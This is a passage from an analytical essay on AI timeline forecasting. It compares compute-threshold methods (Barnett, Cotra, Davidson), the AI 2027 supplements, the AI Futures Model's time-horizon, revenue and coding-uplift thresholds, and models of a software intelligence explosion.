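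The new assumptions are harder to check. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, identifies the two main ones as that passing for human is enough to show competence and that existing scaling laws will continue to hold. An estimate of 1e35 FLOP extends Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law more than 11 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla. The law's constants also describe ordinary internet text and may differ for scientific writing.

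One reader of Barnett's post raised the related problem that developers may already have used most of the scientific papers available to them. Training on more web pages could keep lowering the average loss without making a model better at science, and the scaling law has no term for data quality. Barnett also treats writing a good paper as a stand-in for all of research, including the experiments. He defends this by assuming that the papers are honest and sound, so someone or something must have done the work. But a model trained on finished papers gets little data on the failed attempts behind them.

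He wrote that the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he thought the existing models were probably worse.

### Barnett's estimate in Davidson's model

Barnett's own central estimate was 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 1e40 a reasonable hard upper bound. In a comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, he later centred his distribution on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. That centre is lower than the method's median partly because he adjusts for the method giving an upper bound.

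Barnett suggested putting his estimate into Davidson's model but had not done so. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* tried it, entering 1e30 and 1e35 in place of 1e36, and the model gave dates between about 2029 and 2044. When the commenter also raised the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, as Kokotajlo had, the range narrowed to between 2027 and 2033, and the date for the 1e35 requirement became 11 years earlier.

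These figures are rough because the commenter modified several of the website's preset scenarios without listing all the settings. A requirement of 1e35 gave 2044, the same year as Davidson's best-guess run with 1e36. Davidson's model also measures compute with 2020 algorithms, and the commenter doesn't mention converting from 2022 algorithms. Accounting for those two years of progress would raise the requirement by a factor of about 1.7 at Davidson's assumed rate, or nine if efficiency tripled each year. An order of magnitude moves Davidson's dates by about two years, so the missing conversion matters much less than the five orders of magnitude between the two ends of Barnett's estimate.

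Epoch AI built its own forecasting tool on the method, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which combines investment in training, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and Barnett's compute requirement. Apart from the source of the requirement, the tool is close to Cotra's framework, and Epoch AI describes her report as the most similar earlier work. Epoch AI therefore already had an alternative to Cotra's number when it published GATE in 2025, but GATE credits its threshold to her.

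### What AI 2027 used

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, with supplements that set out its forecasts. The scenario describes AI taking over coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent within about a year.

The timelines supplement forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers much faster and run as many copies. One of its two methods extended a trend from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the AI completes with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%.

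The takeoff supplement's forecast started from the point when that coder existed. The supplement divided the path from there to superintelligence into milestones, estimated how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, and then shortened those times to account for AI's help with the research.

According to the AI Futures Project, the supplements used neither a training requirement based on the brain nor Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% of tasks. As in his model, AI that can do some research speeds up the arrival of AI that can do more. The takeoff supplement also had a parameter, r, for diminishing returns to research. If r was greater than 1, progress could accelerate without extra compute, as in Davidson's model. The supplement estimated r crudely, by working backwards from a guess at how long people would need to reach the first milestone.

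The timelines supplement didn't properly account for research getting harder as algorithms improved, which is an important part of Davidson's model. As a result, AI that doubled the pace of research would have doubled the growth of efficiency indefinitely. Its authors hadn't noticed that they were assuming this. They later corrected it and lowered their estimates of how much early AI would help, which together moved their predicted date by about two years.

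The scenario's dates don't come directly from either supplement. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in 2024, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The takeoff supplement influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the two supplements mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Replacing Cotra's threshold in these models therefore does little to explain why the story is set in 2027.

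### A threshold from time horizons

In December 2025 the project replaced both supplements with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. In later updates, the project defines the milestone as the point when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

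The model still needs a level of effective compute for this milestone. To find it, the project first simulates progress as if people had done all the research, which gives the effective compute corresponding to each measured time horizon. It then extrapolates this relationship to the horizon needed for an Automated Coder and uses the effective compute at that point as the threshold.

This avoids some of the problems with Cotra's estimate. It doesn't require deciding how much computation a brain performs or whether evolution is a useful comparison. The model measures effective compute relative to present-day training methods, so it doesn't need to convert a figure from 2020. Each new AI system that METR tests also adds a data point.

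This method leaves two large uncertainties. One is how long a horizon to require. In the project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it should be closer to 100 years. The other is how much extra effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes. A constant doubling rate would make the trend exponential, but the project expects doublings to get easier, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, which a constant doubling rate never reaches.

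The two uncertainties interact. Suppose AI has an 80% horizon of one working hour, the next doubling will take four months, and effective compute grows steadily, so time can serve as a proxy for compute.

| Required horizon (working time) | Doublings | Years at a constant rate | Years if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
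| 3 years | 12.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 years | 17.6 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, the choice of required horizon changes the date by more than three years. If doublings get quicker, it changes the date by one year, and the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 years. Someone confident that doublings will keep getting quicker therefore hardly needs to know the required horizon.

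The full model is just as sensitive to the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's other settings, a constant doubling rate delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. It moved back to 2030 if the doubling time was about four months, the faster rate seen in recent systems. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling gets could move the date from 2028 to 2049. That note proposes a model with eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, partly because its author distrusted this dependence on time horizons.

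Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They conclude that horizons grow in proportion to compute, so a slowdown in compute would slow AI's progress on long tasks. Their model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, which the AI Futures Model allows. But both models give reasons not to extend METR's trend by calendar date, as if it would continue regardless of investment.

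### What the AI Futures Model keeps and leaves out

The AI Futures Model keeps effective compute as its measure of progress, as well as the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Like Davidson's model, it includes diminishing returns to research and bottlenecks from the tasks AI cannot yet do. In most of its simulations, better software contributes more to progress towards AGI than additional physical compute does.

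The model uses an S-shaped curve, rather than Davidson's gap, to set the share of coding tasks AI can do as effective compute grows. The curve reaches full automation at the Automated Coder threshold. The project also fits the curve to its estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding. The threshold therefore affects the period of partial automation as well as its end, much as it does in GATE.

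Coding is a narrower target than Davidson's AGI, so the threshold for an Automated Coder and the 1e36 FLOP figure are estimates of different quantities. To get from coding to the rest of AI research, the model tracks research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. It then converts ability at AI research into ability at other cognitive work, a step the project calls very rough. These later steps now contain some of the uncertainty that Cotra put into the training requirement.

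The AI Futures Model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which Davidson's simulation includes. The user enters a forecast for the growth of physical compute, and automation doesn't change it. Leaving out these effects removes some of Davidson's least certain inputs, such as the date when investors recognise AI's potential and the returns to hardware research. But the authors then have to use their judgement to allow for them.

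With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. He raised this to 60%, largely because AI might also speed up hardware and the rest of the economy. In a later update, Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, made a similar correction by capping the length of takeoff in each simulation, with the cap drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

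With median parameters, the new model moved the date for a superhuman coder from January 2027, in the AI 2027 supplement, to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to less help from AI before that point, and about one year each to revised parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and including the compute needed for experiments. The switch from supplements to a full model thus moved the date further than many of the disputes about the threshold would.

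### Forecasts and further changes in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates back towards the present. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New systems had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about half a year. Forecasters can thus revise a threshold based on performance in response to new evidence, although this revision rested on one forecaster's impression.

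By August 2026 the AI Futures Project said its reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. The project added two other ways to set the threshold, and each forecaster now gives each of the three a weight.

One way to set the threshold uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they expect of a company with an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

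The project prefers the other, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

Months to Automated Coder = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at the milestone and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. This gives 21 months, or about May 2028.

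The uplift at the milestone is easier to estimate than the required horizon, and an error in it matters less. Raising U from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift is weaker. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey, but staff of an AI company may overestimate it. With the other values fixed, the Automated Coder is about 13 months away if today's uplift is 4 and about 44 months away if it is 1.04.

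All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves limited weight. The same few people chose the parameters for each method, and the project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. The methods share the same compute forecasts and the same account of automated research, so comparing them tests only their thresholds.

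The August forecasts were slightly earlier than the spring ones and assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. With Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He reduced these to 60% and 80% because the model seemed too confident. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forum copy of the same post, noted that Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predictions had still not converged, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

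The update also casts doubt on the quantity used to set all these thresholds. The AI Futures Project now displays the Epoch index by default instead of effective compute, partly because it finds it increasingly hard to treat training compute as the one number that determines what AI can do. The index makes results easier to compare with new systems, but inside the model it is just a rescaled logarithm of effective compute, so the model still assumes that a single measure of compute determines what AI can do.

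### Starting after the threshold

Davidson later worked on a model that needs no training requirement. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Houlden start when AI has already automated AI research and ask whether better software alone could make progress accelerate. The model does not cover whether reaching that starting point takes 1e29 or 1e39 FLOP.

The most important input is then r, the returns to software research. If r stays constant and the AI workforce grows in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about six years at Davidson's earlier estimate of 1.25, about three years if r is 2, and about 25 years if r is 0.8. This calculation ignores physical limits and shortages of compute for experiments, but it shows that uncertainty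 about r can matter as much here as uncertainty about the threshold did in the Full Takeoff Model.

Davidson and Houlden estimate r mainly from how quickly developers have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance, and then adjust it upwards because better algorithms also improve performance at a given level of compute. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a better guide to whether progress will accelerate. In its median case, improvements in taste alone would not be enough for acceleration, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last, but doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations. It also sees its own model's inclusion of growth in the compute supply during takeoff as an advantage.

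The threshold still has some influence on models that start after automation. Their results depend on how much compute is available at the start, which determines how many AI researchers can run and how many experiments they can do. If automation takes more training compute, it will probably arrive later, when the world has more chips. For this reason, Kokotajlo suggests that takeoff could be extremely fast if AGI comes late, although his own model associates later dates with slower takeoffs. Getting a calendar date from Davidson and Houlden's model also requires a forecast of when AI research will become automated, which their model doesn't provide.
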